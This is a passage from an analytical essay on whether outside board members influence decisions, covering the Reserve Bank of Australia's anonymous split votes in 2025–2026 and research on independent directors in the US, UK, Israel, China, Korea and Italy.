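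By July 2025 the Bank had handed corporate governance to a separate board, cut rate meetings from eleven a year to eight, spread each over two days and introduced a press conference after every decision, according to The Adviser's *RBA voting split 'not about direction but timing' says RBA governor* (2025). That month it also began publishing vote totals, without names.

The panel had recommended anonymity because it feared that attaching names to votes would stifle frank discussion and expose members to lobbying. It acknowledged that it knew of no evidence of such lobbying in countries that publish named votes.

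### What the vote totals prove

The first published vote was split, and at least three more split votes have followed. Only three of the nine members are officials, so readers can work out from each vote total the minimum number of outsiders on each side.

| Meeting | Decision | Vote | Fewest outsiders in the majority | Fewest outsiders dissenting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Hold at 3.85% | 6–3 | 3 | 0 |
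| March 2026 | Raise to 4.10% | 5–4 | 2 | 1 |
| May 2026 | Raise to 4.35% | 8–1 | 5 | 0 |
| November 2026 | Raise to 4.85% | 6–3 | 3 | 0 |

Some decisions were unanimous, including the holds in November 2025, as Johnson reported in The Nightly, and in June and August 2026, according to the RBA's minutes. The four split decisions had eleven dissents in total. If every other decision from July 2025 to November 2026 was unanimous, about one vote in ten was a dissent, still well below the recent British rate.

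Only the March vote proves that an outsider dissented. The two 6–3 votes come close to proving it, because the only alternative is that all three officials lost to six united outsiders. In May the lone dissenter could have been any member, including the Governor. But at least two of the three officials must have backed the rise, so the outsiders can't have overruled the officials.

In March, the rate would have stayed at 3.85% if any one of the five members who voted for the rise had switched. At least two of those five were outsiders. That does not show that having outsiders on the board changed the result, because four different splits between outsiders and insiders could have produced the same 5–4 total.

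| Officials for–against | Outsiders for–against | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 2–4 | The officials prevailed although most outsiders opposed them |
| 2–1 | 3–3 | The outsiders cancelled out and the officials' majority carried the vote |
| 1–2 | 4–2 | The outsiders reversed the officials' decision |
| 0–3 | 5–1 | The outsiders reversed a unanimous group of officials |

The Governor, Michele Bullock, could have been on the losing side in any of the last three cases, so nobody outside the board can tell whether she lost or whether the board has ended its long record of never overruling the executives. The new board may have disagreed more openly than the old one while still giving management what it wanted every time.

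In March all the members agreed that rates would probably have to rise soon, according to the RBA's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Board Meeting* (2026), but the minority wanted to wait until the effects of the conflict in the Middle East were clearer. Bullock said they disagreed about timing, not direction, according to O'Leary's *Timing Drove Split Vote, Not Direction-Bullock*. The May vote supports her. Unless the membership changed in between, at least three of the four members who had opposed the March rise voted for the next one.

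She had said much the same about the July 2025 split, when three members wanted a cut. The board made that cut at its next meeting, in August. The dissenters may have helped persuade their colleagues, but the majority had said in July that it was only waiting for more evidence that inflation was on track. If so, the cut might have come in August anyway.

The lone dissenter in May thought that the economy had been under less strain before the conflict than the staff had judged, and expected inflation to return to target in an appropriate time without another rate rise, according to the RBA's minutes. That is the kind of challenge to economic judgements that the review panel had found lacking. But a Treasury Secretary with a separate set of forecasts might also make it, so the dissent is not clear evidence of the outsiders' influence.

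In November the disagreement was less obviously about timing. Tchetchenian (2026) reported in *RBA board members concerned economy on precipice of 'sharper' downturn* that the three dissenters feared the economy was close to a "materially sharper downturn" and pointed to the harm from higher unemployment. They wanted to see how much the year's four earlier rate increases had slowed the economy. The majority feared that waiting would make inflation harder to control.

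### Why did the splits appear?

Part of the change may be in what the Bank records. The review counted how often the old board rejected an executive recommendation and found no cases in a decade. The new totals count individual dissents, which the old board did not record, so three of its members could have had doubts at every meeting without the voting record showing it. Comparing the decade without a rejection to the four split votes therefore exaggerates how much behaviour changed, by an unknown amount.

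The choices also became harder. In November 2026 the Bank expected inflation to return to the top of its 2–3% target range only in late 2027, about three quarters later than it had previously forecast, according to the RBA's *Statement by the Monetary Policy Board* (2026). It also expected unemployment to rise by more than it had thought in August. Raising rates would help reduce inflation but worsen unemployment, so reasonable members could easily disagree. But the old board faced very hard choices in the pandemic and still never voted against the executives, so difficulty alone is probably not enough to produce formal opposition.

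New people are another possible cause, although four of the six outsiders on the board in July 2025 (Ian Harper, Carolyn Hewson, Iain Ross and Alison Watkins) had served on the old board. One of the two newcomers, the economist Renée Fry-McKibbin, had sat on the review panel. By March 2026 another academic economist, Bruce Preston, had joined and Watkins had left. Three economists or business people could account for many of the eleven dissents, but this can't be checked because the votes are anonymous.

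Bullock attributed the March split partly to the board's unusual majority of outsiders, which in her view allows for different but reasonable judgements. The old board also had a majority of outsiders, so that alone cannot explain why splits appeared after 2025. Longer meetings and better access to staff are more plausible explanations because they were new. But the membership and the economy changed at around the same time, and Australia has no second board that got one reform without the others for comparison.

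The review panel recommended publishing the Bank's internal papers after five years. If the Bank does so, the papers for the July 2025 meeting will come out in 2030 and may show whether the board rejected the executives' recommendation.

### Did publication itself change the debate?

Publishing vote totals gives members a reason to take a formal position instead of going along with a broad agreement. It might also change what they say before they vote. The best evidence on this comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. The economists Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat studied its transcripts in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018).

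The Federal Reserve had taped the committee's meetings for years to help staff write the minutes, and most members believed staff then erased the tapes. The existence of transcripts came to light in 1993 under pressure from Congress, and the Fed agreed to publish them after five years. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought their words were private with what they said once they knew the public would read them.

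Theory predicts two opposite effects. Members who expect scrutiny may prepare better, which Hansen, McMahon and Prat call discipline. They may also avoid saying anything that could look foolish or out of line, which is conformity. Both effects should be stronger for newer members, whose reputations are less established. So the researchers used software to sort the transcripts by topic, then compared how newer members' and veterans' speech changed after 1993. This comparison excludes the effects of anything that influenced everyone equally, such as a change in the economy.

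They found both effects. When the committee discussed the state of the economy, newer members covered more topics and cited more figures than before, relative to veterans. When it debated interest rates, they joined in less freely. To see which effect mattered more, the researchers measured how far each member's choice of topics carried over into what colleagues talked about later. Newer members became more influential on this measure, which suggests the gain from preparation outweighed the loss from caution. But the measure covers only what members discussed, so it can't show whether they chose better interest rates.

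Australia publishes much less about individuals, but much sooner. Members whose names never appear beside their votes have less to gain in public from preparing well and less to fear from dissenting. But the Governor is in the room and sees who dissents, so anonymity offers little protection to a member who conforms to stay on good terms with the chair. Anonymity also makes it harder for outsiders to raise an alarm. Markets and journalists learn that three members objected in November 2026, but no outsider can use the published vote to put a personal reputation behind the objection.

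## Do companies with more independent directors behave differently?

Company boards rarely publish their votes, so researchers who study independent directors mostly look at profits, share prices and whether the company dismisses a failing chief executive. These results matter more than votes, but many other things affect them too, so an independent director who changes one decision a year may have no visible effect on the accounts.

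### No link on average

Simple comparisons have mostly found no difference. *Board Composition, Corporate Performance, and the Cadbury Committee Recommendation* (Dahya and McConnell, 2007) summarises a well-known comparison by Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black, using 1991 board data for 828 US companies. Bhagat and Black found no significant relation between the make-up of the board and long-run performance. Companies that did badly tended to appoint more outsiders, but their performance did not then improve.

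Fogel, Ma and Morck (2014), in *Powerful Independent Directors*, got a similar result for 1,956 US companies between 1998 and 2009. They used Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. Companies with a majority of independent directors had no higher Q than the rest, and neither did those with a two-thirds majority. A larger share of independent directors was associated with a lower Q.

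These results are weak evidence that outsiders do nothing, because troubled companies add outsiders. Suppose every company appoints more of them when its return on assets (annual profit as a percentage of assets) falls two points below its rivals', and the new directors then raise it by two points. A researcher who compared companies afterwards would find that those with more outsiders had the same return as the others.

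Dahya and McConnell give two more reasons why studies could miss a real effect. First, if each company already has the board that suits it, differences between boards will not predict performance. Second, outsiders have dominated most large US boards for so long that there are few insider-run boards to compare them with. In Fogel and colleagues' data, independent directors had the majority in 91% of cases.

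### When a director dies suddenly

A sudden death removes a director for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects. *The value of independent directors* (Nguyen and Nielsen, 2010) studied 229 sudden deaths of US company directors between 1994 and 2007, including 108 deaths of independent directors. After an independent director died, the company's share price fell by 0.85% on average. That was about $35 million for an average company in the study, according to a summary by the Hong Kong university HKUST (2011).

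The fall was larger when the director had held the board's swing vote, chaired the board or sat on the audit committee. It was 1.8 percentage points smaller when the current chief executive had appointed the director. That difference is twice the average fall, so investors may have seen little value in the independence of these directors. Each year of service also reduced the fall by 0.16 points. On that estimate, twelve years on a board reduces the fall about as much as being appointed by the current chief executive. The draft EU guidelines would presume that a director is no longer independent after twelve years.

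Some of the directors who died sat on several boards, so Nguyen and Nielsen could separate the value of independence from the value of the individual. They found that independence still mattered after accounting for the possibility that independent directors are more capable people.

Share prices reflect only what investors believe, though. If independent directors reassure investors without changing any decisions, the price could still fall when one dies, so legitimation alone might explain the average result. It less easily explains why investors cared about the swing vote, which matters only if directors sometimes use it. The price change also depends on how the director compares with the likely replacement, who will often be another outsider, so the study doesn't measure how much an outsider adds compared with an insider in the same seat.

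### Firing the chief executive

Dismissing a chief executive is one of the few big decisions that clearly belong to the board, so it is a better test of independent directors' influence than profits are. An early test came in Britain, where a committee chaired by Sir Adrian Cadbury recommended in December 1992 that listed companies have at least three outside directors and stop letting one person be both chairman and chief executive. Companies could refuse, but from June 1993 the London Stock Exchange made them explain why.

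Dahya, McConnell and Travlos (2002), in *The Cadbury Committee, Corporate Performance, and Top Management Turnover*, followed 460 industrial companies from 1989 to 1996. Of these, 288 adopted both recommendations during the period and 150 had complied all along. Outsiders' share of board seats at the adopters rose from 26% to 47%, mostly because companies added seats, not because insiders left. Forced departures of chief executives at the adopters rose from 2.7% a year to 5.0%. At the companies that had always complied, the rate went from 3.8% to 3.1%, a change that could be due to chance.

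The next table shows the number of forced departures in the four years before and the four years after the change, with companies grouped by their profitability compared with their industry.

| Earlier profitability | Adopters, before | Adopters, after | Always complied, 1989–92 | Always complied, 1993–96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst quarter | 16 | 31 | 15 | 15 |
| Second worst | 8 | 20 | 6 | 5 |
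| Second best | 6 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Best quarter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 28 extra dismissals at the adopters, 27 were at companies in the less profitable half, so boards had become less patient with poor results rather than harsher in general.

It is less certain that the outsiders were responsible. The adopters added outsiders, enlarged their boards and separated the roles of chairman and chief executive at about the same time. When Dahya and colleagues put all three changes into one statistical model, separating the roles made almost no difference to how closely dismissals followed performance. A larger share of outsiders did strengthen the link, but an estimate that large would arise by chance about 7 or 8% of the time, and the result for bigger boards was nearly as strong.

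*Executive turnover in UK firms* (2003) reached a different conclusion with data for 1990 to 1995. Managers seemed to lose their jobs faster after the Cadbury report, but the study found no evidence that this was because boards had become more likely to remove poor performers. Its data end three years after the report, when many companies had had little time to change. The British evidence as a whole is also weakened because companies chose whether to comply. A company that had already decided to be tougher on its chief executive might have added outsiders for the same reason.

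After the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq introduced rules in 2003 that required most listed US companies to have a majority of independent directors. These companies also had to have committees made up only of independent directors to nominate new directors, set executives' pay and oversee the audit. Guo and Masulis (2019), in *Board Structure and Monitoring*, followed 1,231 companies from 1996 to 2009. Many had already met the rules in advance, so they could serve as a comparison group.

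Let s be the rise in the probability that a company forces out its chief executive when its performance drops from good (better than three quarters of companies) to poor (worse than three quarters). Guo and Masulis in effect estimated

extra effect = (s after − s before, at companies forced to change) − (s after − s before, at companies that already complied)

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that made all boards stricter after Enron. At companies without an independent majority, s was 1.5 percentage points before the rule when measured by share returns. After the rule, it rose by 2.4 points more than at the comparison companies. That increase is small in absolute terms, about one extra dismissal for every forty companies whose results go from good to poor, but it more than doubles the old response. It is close to Dahl's measure of power, which was also a difference between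 two probabilities.

The independence of the committee that nominates directors had a separate effect. Where companies had to make this committee fully independent, s rose by an extra 2.0 points, and it rose significantly even at those whose boards already had an independent majority. The effect was stronger where the chief executive had sat on the committee. Before the reforms, 95% of companies without an independent majority also lacked an independent nominating committee, so older studies of board independence may have partly measured the effect of who chose the directors. Chief executives had plenty of influence over that choice. Fogel and colleagues cite a 2003 British survey in which almost half of outside directors got the job through personal contacts or friendships, and only 4% had a formal interview.

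Independent audit and pay committees made no significant difference to dismissals. This is to be expected if the results reflect the committees' actual work, since neither committee is responsible for choosing directors or replacing the chief executive. If the results came instead from greater public pressure on companies that lagged behind on governance, dismissals would probably also have become more sensitive to performance at companies that had to change their audit or pay committees.

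Guo and Masulis compared each company that had to change with similar ones in its industry, but could match them only on observable characteristics. They also point out that the total number of dismissals may not rise when boards become stricter, because chief executives may work harder. A count of dismissals would not show this anticipatory influence.

### Did the companies do better?

More dismissals are not necessarily an improvement, because a board can fire the wrong person. Dahya and McConnell looked at profits in a larger British sample of 1,124 companies. Among those that increased their outside directors to at least three, the average return on assets rose from 7.8% in the year before the change to 9.7% two years after it. The average for other companies in their industries rose from 9.5% to 9.6%. Most of the improvement came from slower growth in overheads. Separating the roles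 of chairman and chief executive had no effect on profits.

The companies that added outsiders had performed worse than their rivals before the change and matched them afterward. Some of that gain could be an ordinary recovery from a bad spell. But their share prices rose by an average of 0.44% over two days when they announced the appointments, compared with 0.17% for announcements of new inside directors, so investors at least expected some benefit. Britain may have had more to gain than the United States, because many British boards started with only one or two outsiders.

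### Outsiders who can't find out

The US reforms produced no such average gain. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, argue that two opposite effects cancelled out. Outsiders improved performance at companies that were easy to learn about and worsened it at those that were hard to learn about.

A 2007 draft of *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* sets out the reasoning as a small model. C is what it costs outsiders to become informed about the company. The value of having outsiders in control instead of insiders is

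Δ(C) = V_out(C) − V_in(C)

V_out and V_in are the company's value under outsider and insider control, and Δ is V_out minus V_in. Δ is positive when outsiders can easily get information about the company. It falls as information becomes harder to get (higher C), and eventually turns negative, because outsiders' lack of information does more damage when they control the board. If companies always chose the better board, a rule requiring more outsiders could only reduce their value.

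But the chief executive also gets a private benefit, α, from a friendly board, and so accepts outsider control only if Δ(C) is greater than α. The rule helps shareholders when Δ(C) is between zero and α, because outsiders would have been better for them and the chief executive was keeping outsiders out. It hurts shareholders when Δ(C) is negative, because insiders were the better choice.

To test this, Duchin and colleagues measured C, how hard a company is to learn about, using data on stock analysts, who also study companies from outside. They treated a company as hard to learn about if few analysts followed it, if the analysts' earnings forecasts were often wrong, or if the analysts disagreed with each other. They combined the three measures into an index from 1 (easy to learn about) to 3 (hard).

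They then used the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that required every listed company's audit committee to consist entirely of independent directors. In 2000, 36% of the companies in their sample fell short of this. Over the next five years those companies increased the outsiders' share of the board by about 11 percentage points more than companies that already complied. Duchin and colleagues used only this predicted part of the change in each board, and discarded the part that companies might have chosen because of how they were doing. They estimated

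ΔV = β ΔI + γ (C × ΔI) + other factors

where ΔV is the change in performance from 2000 to 2005 and ΔI is the predicted change in the outsiders' share. The effect of more outsiders is therefore β + γC. A negative γ means that outsiders become less useful as information gets more expensive.

The table below shows the draft's estimates for a ten-point increase in the outsiders' share. The middle row is the midpoint of the other two because the formula is linear.

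| Cost of information | Return on assets | Tobin's Q | Share returns over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (index 1) | +2.9 points | +19% | +88 points |
| Medium (index 2) | −0.5 points | −6% | +9 points |
| High (index 3) | −3.9 points | −31% | −69 points |

The pattern fits the theory well, and it held up when Duchin and colleagues used each of the three analyst measures separately. But the estimated effects are so large that they are hard to believe. Ten points is one seat on a ten-member board, and few people would expect one extra outsider to raise or lower annual return on assets by several points. When the analysis didn't isolate the forced changes, the estimated effect on return on assets at companies that are easy to learn about was only about a sixth as large.

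Atanasov and Black (2021), in *The Trouble with Instruments*, found a more basic problem. The method works only if companies that had to change were otherwise like those that didn't. When Atanasov and Black compared only similar companies, not meeting the rule beforehand no longer predicted a significant increase in outsiders, which left no forced change to study. The two groups had also been following different trends before the law. The published article's reference list includes 2015 comments by Duchin and colleagues on an earlier version of the critique, but the article still calls the method unusable on these data.

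Atanasov and Black say that other studies of the same reforms share the problem. Guo and Masulis partly meet the objection by matching similar companies, and they compare changes over time instead of using Duchin and colleagues' method. Their result therefore looks more reliable, though it depends on the two groups having followed similar trends before the reforms, which Atanasov and Black tell researchers to check.

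It is still plausible that outsiders need information to be useful, but the numbers in the table should carry little weight. The analyst measures are also an indirect guide to what directors know, because a director can ask for internal documents that analysts never see, and a company can change how much it reveals. In *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, Armstrong reports results suggesting that companies adjust their openness to suit what a particular board needs to know. If so, the difficulty of getting information is partly management's choice, and stronger information rights could reduce it.

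### Directors who can stand up to the chief executive

Even a well-informed director may keep quiet. Fogel and colleagues suspect that many independent directors defer to the chief executive by reflex, an idea they draw from Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience. Milgram told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks, and about two thirds continued to the maximum. In one version, a second psychologist criticised the experiment, and the volunteers stopped obeying. Criticism from a fellow volunteer had a smaller effect. Fogel and colleagues reasoned that an independent director might likewise need enough standing to be a credible rival to the chief executive.

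They measured standing by business connections. From records of more than 300,000 directors and top executives, they linked any two people who had ever served at the same company in the same year. They then scored each person in four ways:

- the number of direct contacts
- how few steps separated the person from everyone else
- how often the person lay on the shortest route between two others
- how well connected the person's contacts were

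A director counted as powerful if he or she ranked in the top fifth on at least three of these measures. A powerful independent board was one where most directors were independent and most of those were powerful.

Companies with such boards had a Tobin's Q about 4% higher than other companies, although ordinary independent majorities made no difference in the same data. When companies with such boards announced takeovers, their shares did 1.6 percentage points better than those of other bidders, which suggests that they made fewer bad bids. Their unusual accounting adjustments, which can make profits look better, were about half as large as those of other companies. Their chief executives were also more likely to lose their jobs after poor share returns.

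Companies that are already successful may attract well-connected directors, so Fogel and colleagues also studied sudden deaths. Share prices fell by 0.29% over three days when a powerful independent director died, a third of the fall that Nguyen and Nielsen found for independent directors in general. If these deaths had no effect, a result that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. When a less connected independent director died, prices rose slightly. The direction of these changes supports the theory, but the evidence is thin. The higher valuations are also not statistically significant in data from before the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms took effect.

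Directors make connections by sitting on boards, but board work takes time. Fich and Shivdasani (2006), in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, called a board busy if most of its outside directors held three or more directorships. When performance was poor, independent but busy boards were no quicker to replace the chief executive than boards dominated by insiders. Share prices tended to rise when a busy outside director left. Fogel and colleagues' results held after adjusting for busy boards, perhaps because their measure counts past colleagues as well as present ones. Someone who has served on many boards but now sits on only one or two can have standing and still have time for the work.

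### Risk committees

Some companies have a board risk committee, which oversees the risks the company faces or creates. It is the closest equivalent in ordinary companies to an AI company's safety committee. Much of the research on risk committees concerns banks, and two studies have conflicting findings.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored large US banking groups on the strength and independence of their risk management. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer had senior rank and high pay relative to the chief executive, and if its board's risk committee met often and included an independent director with finance experience. Banks with high scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses during it.

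In *Voluntary Risk Management Committee Formation* (2015), Christine Hines and Gary Peters studied US financial companies that voluntarily set up risk committees and found little evidence of benefits in the short run. Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict this result for a committee that exists to reassure outsiders.

The two findings are compatible, because Ellul and Yerramilli measured much more than whether a committee existed. A bank can create a committee quickly, but giving a risk officer the rank and pay to contradict traders is expensive and makes enemies. However, their score combines the roles of insiders and outsiders, and the risk officer is an insider, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the independent directors. Cautious banks may also have chosen both strong risk officers and safer loans.

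Short-run results are a poor way to judge a committee meant to prevent rare disasters. Suppose each company has a 2% chance of a disaster every year and a good risk committee halves it. Among 100 companies over three years, the committees would reduce the expected number of disasters from six to three. That difference could easily be luck, so a study of that size would probably not detect the committees' effect.

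## What do outside directors do inside the boardroom?

Profits and dismissals are poor evidence of what directors do from month to month. Better evidence comes from a few places where researchers have obtained board minutes or the law makes companies publish how each outside director voted.

### Eleven companies' minutes

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What do Boards Really Do?*, analysed 4,758 pages of minutes from eleven Israeli companies in which the state owned a large stake. The minutes record what each person said at 402 board and committee meetings, covering one year at each company between 2007 and 2009. Government ministers appointed the directors, and the law barred the chief executive from sitting on the board. Apart from a few employee representatives, the directors were therefore outsiders to the company, although some worked for the ministries that owned it. The chief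 executive still attended nearly every meeting.

These boards rejected the chief executive's proposal outright in 0.9% of their decisions and partly in another 1.5%. On business matters, the combined figure was 1%. Management gave directors a single option 99% of the time.

They were more active in other ways. They asked for more information or an update on 8% of the items they discussed (from 1% at one company to 21% at another). They also took the initiative on 8.1% of items, usually by making a small change to the proposal and less often by working out a new policy. In 63% of meetings, the board did at least one of these things or withheld full support from a proposal.

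That 63% is less impressive than it sounds, because a single request for an update was enough to count, and the minutes don't show whether management always supplied what directors asked for. Directors were most active on audits, contracts and personnel. One board spent two meetings rewriting the rules on which employees got a company car. When another company had to replace a major strategic partner, the chief executive chose the new one and told the board afterwards, and the directors voted on only the legal papers, two meetings later.

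Counting votes misses some disagreements. Two boards thought the proposed annual budget needed large cuts. One made the chief executive prepare a new budget. The other board's chief executive replied that he saw its interference as close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved his original figures. The voting record would show one rejection and one routine approval, even though both boards started with the same objection.

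Requests for information varied in depth too. Two large companies asked their boards to approve expensive early-retirement plans. The first board accepted a summary figure for the cost without learning the assumptions behind it. The second got a detailed breakdown, asked which employees would qualify and whom the company would hire to replace them, and approved the plan only at the next meeting. The second board made management justify the plan, but there is no sign that the plan changed.

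Four of the eleven companies replaced their chief executive during the year or were in the process of doing so. In at least two of these cases, the board had forced the chief executive out, but the departure would have looked voluntary to the public. Studies that count forced departures from press reports, such as those of the British and American reforms, therefore probably miss some of what boards do.

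Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied eleven state-linked companies, a small and unusual sample, and could not observe conversations outside the meetings. Directors at these companies earned only $185 to $350 per meeting, so directors with more money at stake might be more active.

### Objecting in public in China

Since 2004, listed companies in China have had to disclose the name and reasons of any independent director who votes against a proposal or abstains. Jiang, Wan and Zhao, in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, collected these votes up to 2012. They found 859 contested proposals and estimated that dissent occurred at about 0.6% of board meetings. Usually only one director objected. Ding, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Perceptions, Board Networks, and Directors' Monitoring*, extended the period to 2019 and found dissent on 0.27% of 878,193 proposals.

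About 92% of the contested proposals in the first study passed. The typical board had nine members, three of them independent, and a proposal needed a majority. The three independent directors could therefore block a proposal only if at least two of the other six also withheld their support.

Jiang and colleagues studied which independent directors dissent by comparing those who voted on the same proposal, so differences between companies or proposals can't explain the results. When these directors disagreed, about a third of the votes were dissents. A director who was ten years older than a colleague was about three percentage points less likely to dissent. Directors with more press coverage or more board seats dissented more often. Lawyers were the most likely to dissent, and people who ran other companies were the least likely.

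Chinese independent directors can serve two three-year terms at a company. Those in their first term were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than those in their second, who could not be reappointed. Companies reappointed 45% of dissenters and 56% of non-dissenters, so first-term directors had reason to be careful. Experience in the industry did not explain the gap. By contrast, the prospect of reappointment made no visible difference to how outsiders voted at the Bank of England, where management does not choose them.

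The same data contain a rare hint that directors influence which proposals managers bring to the board. When Jiang and colleagues compared directors across different companies, first-term directors no longer dissented less than second-term directors. They attribute this to managers withholding dubious proposals from directors who are ready to object, which leaves those directors with less to oppose. Other differences between the companies could produce the same pattern.

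Dissent had its clearest effects outside the boardroom. On the day a company disclosed a dissent, newspapers published about eight times their usual number of articles on the company and the issue in dispute. Its share price fell by 2.0% to 2.6% relative to the market over the surrounding weeks, and by 3.0% to 3.5% if it had few institutional investors, such as mutual funds, to monitor it. The next year, the company's new bank loans fell by about 5% of its assets compared with similar companies. The chance that regulators would punish the company rose by about 11 percentage points.

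In June 2004, for example, three independent directors of the listed company Ha Ci opposed deals with its controlling shareholders. The securities regulator immediately opened an investigation, citing the dissent as the trigger, and later penalised the company and its chairman.

The fall in share prices is good evidence that dissent gave investors new information. The later changes in lending and penalties are harder to interpret, because these companies may have been declining anyway. Jiang and colleagues accept that some directors may have objected because they expected regulators to investigate. Still, the regulator almost always investigated after a dissent, so the objection probably affected at least the timing of the investigation.

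Objecting also protects the director. At companies that regulators punished, 44% of independent directors were personally penalized. Dissenting on a related proposal reduced that chance to about 31%. Italian law gives similar protection to a director who is not at fault, promptly has the objection recorded and notifies the chair of the company's statutory auditors. Some directors may therefore dissent to avoid blame for a decision they have little hope of changing.

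Studies disagree about what happens to dissenters' careers. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 10.7% of dissenters left the board before their term ended, compared with 7.1% of other directors. But over three years, dissenters gained 0.15 more seats at other companies than colleagues on the same board. *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (Ma and Khanna, 2013) found that dissenters were more likely to stop being directors altogether, and estimated their average loss at more than 10% of annual income. Du, Hou and colleagues (2018) also found that directors lost board seats after publicly saying no.

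The findings may conflict because they rest on different comparison groups. If a scandal damages everyone on a board, dissenters can do better than their colleagues and still do worse than directors elsewhere. The extra seats in Jiang and colleagues' study also went mainly to directors who were little known beforehand. A director deciding whether to object could not have been confident of a reward.

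### Korean boards that vote proposals down

South Korea also makes companies publish outside directors' votes. *Board Diversity and Director Dissent in Corporate Boards* (Kim and Oh, 2017) covers 43,622 proposals at large listed companies from 2001 to 2014. Boards rejected, postponed or modified only about 1% of them. But when at least one outside director dissented, the proposal usually did not pass unchanged.

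| | China | Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of independent directors | 35% | 53% |
| Contested proposals that passed as proposed | 92% | 27% |
| When the public learns of a dissent | Soon after the vote | Often months later, before the shareholders' meeting |

The Korean outsiders had more votes, which probably explains part of the difference. They also had less to gain from objecting just to get attention, because companies disclosed their votes later. Dissenters were no more likely than other directors to leave the following year.

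Kim and Oh found that boards whose members differed more in age, industry experience and other characteristics rejected more proposals. To test whether diversity caused the rejections, they looked at meetings that an outside director had missed. Absences made the group less diverse, and rejections became less likely. But an absence also removes a possible vote against the proposal, so this test can't separate the effect of a different perspective from the effect of an extra vote.

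Share prices were about 7.5% less volatile in years when a company's board rejected or changed a proposal, but profitability was no higher on average. The outside directors may have stopped some reckless projects, though the lower volatility might also reflect cautious companies being more willing to reject proposals.

A recent count gives a less favorable picture of Korean boards. The Asia Business Daily's *Survey of Board Agendas at 100 Listed Affiliates of Top Conglomerates* covers 2,929 items, mostly from 2025. Fifteen drew an objection or a request to postpone, and boards rejected or postponed eight of those. In most of the eight cases, however, the insiders or controlling shareholder agreed with the outsiders. At Hugel, for example, every director opposed a grant of stock options. When one outside director at LG Electronics objected to buying control of a robotics company, the other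 six directors approved the purchase.

This weakens the evidence in the earlier study. Companies did not have to disclose how insiders voted, and Kim and Oh assumed that insiders supported every proposal. Some of the proposals that outside directors seemed to defeat may have been ones that management no longer wanted.

The newspaper found nine other items that boards modified because of outsiders' opinions, so outsiders had some influence even on proposals that weren't rejected. An outside director also told the newspaper that companies often avoid submitting anything likely to be rejected. If management drops those plans, outsiders have influenced it without a vote. They haven't if management carries out the plans without asking the board, as Australia's central bank did with parts of its pandemic policy.

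### Reasons to keep quiet

Directors may feel loyal to the person who gave them the job. In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Coles, Daniel and Naveen measured this by the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office. They found that the higher this share, the less likely a US company was to dismiss its chief executive for poor performance. Directors who were independent on paper but had joined under the current chief executive did not appear to be effective monitors.

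A chief executive might get this result simply by choosing people who share his opinions. Evidence from China suggests that directors' obligation to the person who appointed them also matters. Ma and Khanna found that independent directors were more likely to dissent once the board chair who had appointed them had left. The 60 days before the chair or the director departed made up only 4% of a director's average tenure but accounted for 27% of dissent, about nine times the rate during the rest of the tenure. Directors' opinions are unlikely to change so abruptly, but a departing director has less to lose from a quarrel. Alternatively, chairs may tend to leave when a company is in trouble, which would give directors more to object to.

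The fact that management often picks the directors can't fully explain unanimous votes. The chief executives of the Israeli companies did not choose their directors, and those boards still approved nearly everything.

Most listed companies in Italy have a controlling shareholder, but since 2005 minority shareholders have been able to elect one or more directors from their own list. In *Dissenting Directors*, Marchetti, Siciliano and Ventoruzzo (2016) collected cases from 2003 to 2016 in which directors voted against a board decision or resigned over a disagreement. The cases include directors who did not count as independent, whom most studies leave out. They suggest that the 2005 reform may have made dissent more common, because the controlling shareholder no longer chooses every director. They also warn that a dissenter can be pursuing a personal agenda or seeking attention. Directors elected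 by minority shareholders, though free of loyalty to the controlling shareholder, may be loyal to the investors who elected them.

Friendship and shared background can have the same effect as a favour. Hwang and Kim, in *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), looked for social ties between directors and chief executives at large US companies, such as a shared university or military background. Many formally independent boards no longer had an independent majority once directors with such ties were not counted as independent. Boards that were independent by both measures paid their chief executives less and linked dismissal more closely to performance. Jiang and colleagues used a similar measure in China and found that a director with a social tie to the company's chair, chief executive or owner was less likely to dissent than a colleague voting on the same proposal.

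Other directors can also punish a critic. For *Keeping Directors in Line* (2003), Westphal and Poonam Khanna (not the Khanna who studied Chinese boards) surveyed directors of large US companies. Directors who had helped limit a chief executive's power, for example by separating that job from the chair's, more often reported that colleagues on their other boards left them out of informal meetings or stopped asking for their advice. Those who experienced this were less likely to support such changes again. The survey relies on directors' own accounts of how others treated them, but it helps explain why a director might stay quiet even without fear of losing the seat.

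In a summary of their work, Khanna and Ma write that Chinese directors face a dilemma because they need a public reputation for actively monitoring management and a private reputation for being friendly to it.

Legal penalties, by contrast, encourage dissent. Ding and colleagues studied Chinese directors who had served on a board with someone whom regulators punished for negligence, excluding the companies where the negligence occurred. After the penalty, these directors became about twice as likely to vote against management, while directors without such a link did not. The effect lasted for several years. Both groups faced the same law, so the increase seems to have come from a reminder of the personal risk, though dissent was still very rare even after it doubled.

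Penalties can also become so large that directors leave. Suppose a seat is worth W to a director, and regulators impose a penalty F with probability p. The director will stay only if pF is less than W, which means p must be less than W/F. According to *Exodus* (Beneish, Lu and colleagues, 2022), China in 2020 raised penalties by a factor of 17 for directors of companies that misreport their finances. In this model, a director who would previously have accepted a 17% risk of being penalized would now accept only 1%.

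Yang reports in *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice* that more directors resigned after the law changed. The increase was greatest at companies more likely to misreport and among directors with more reputation to protect. The law therefore drove some of the outsiders with the most reason to object away from the companies where they were most needed.

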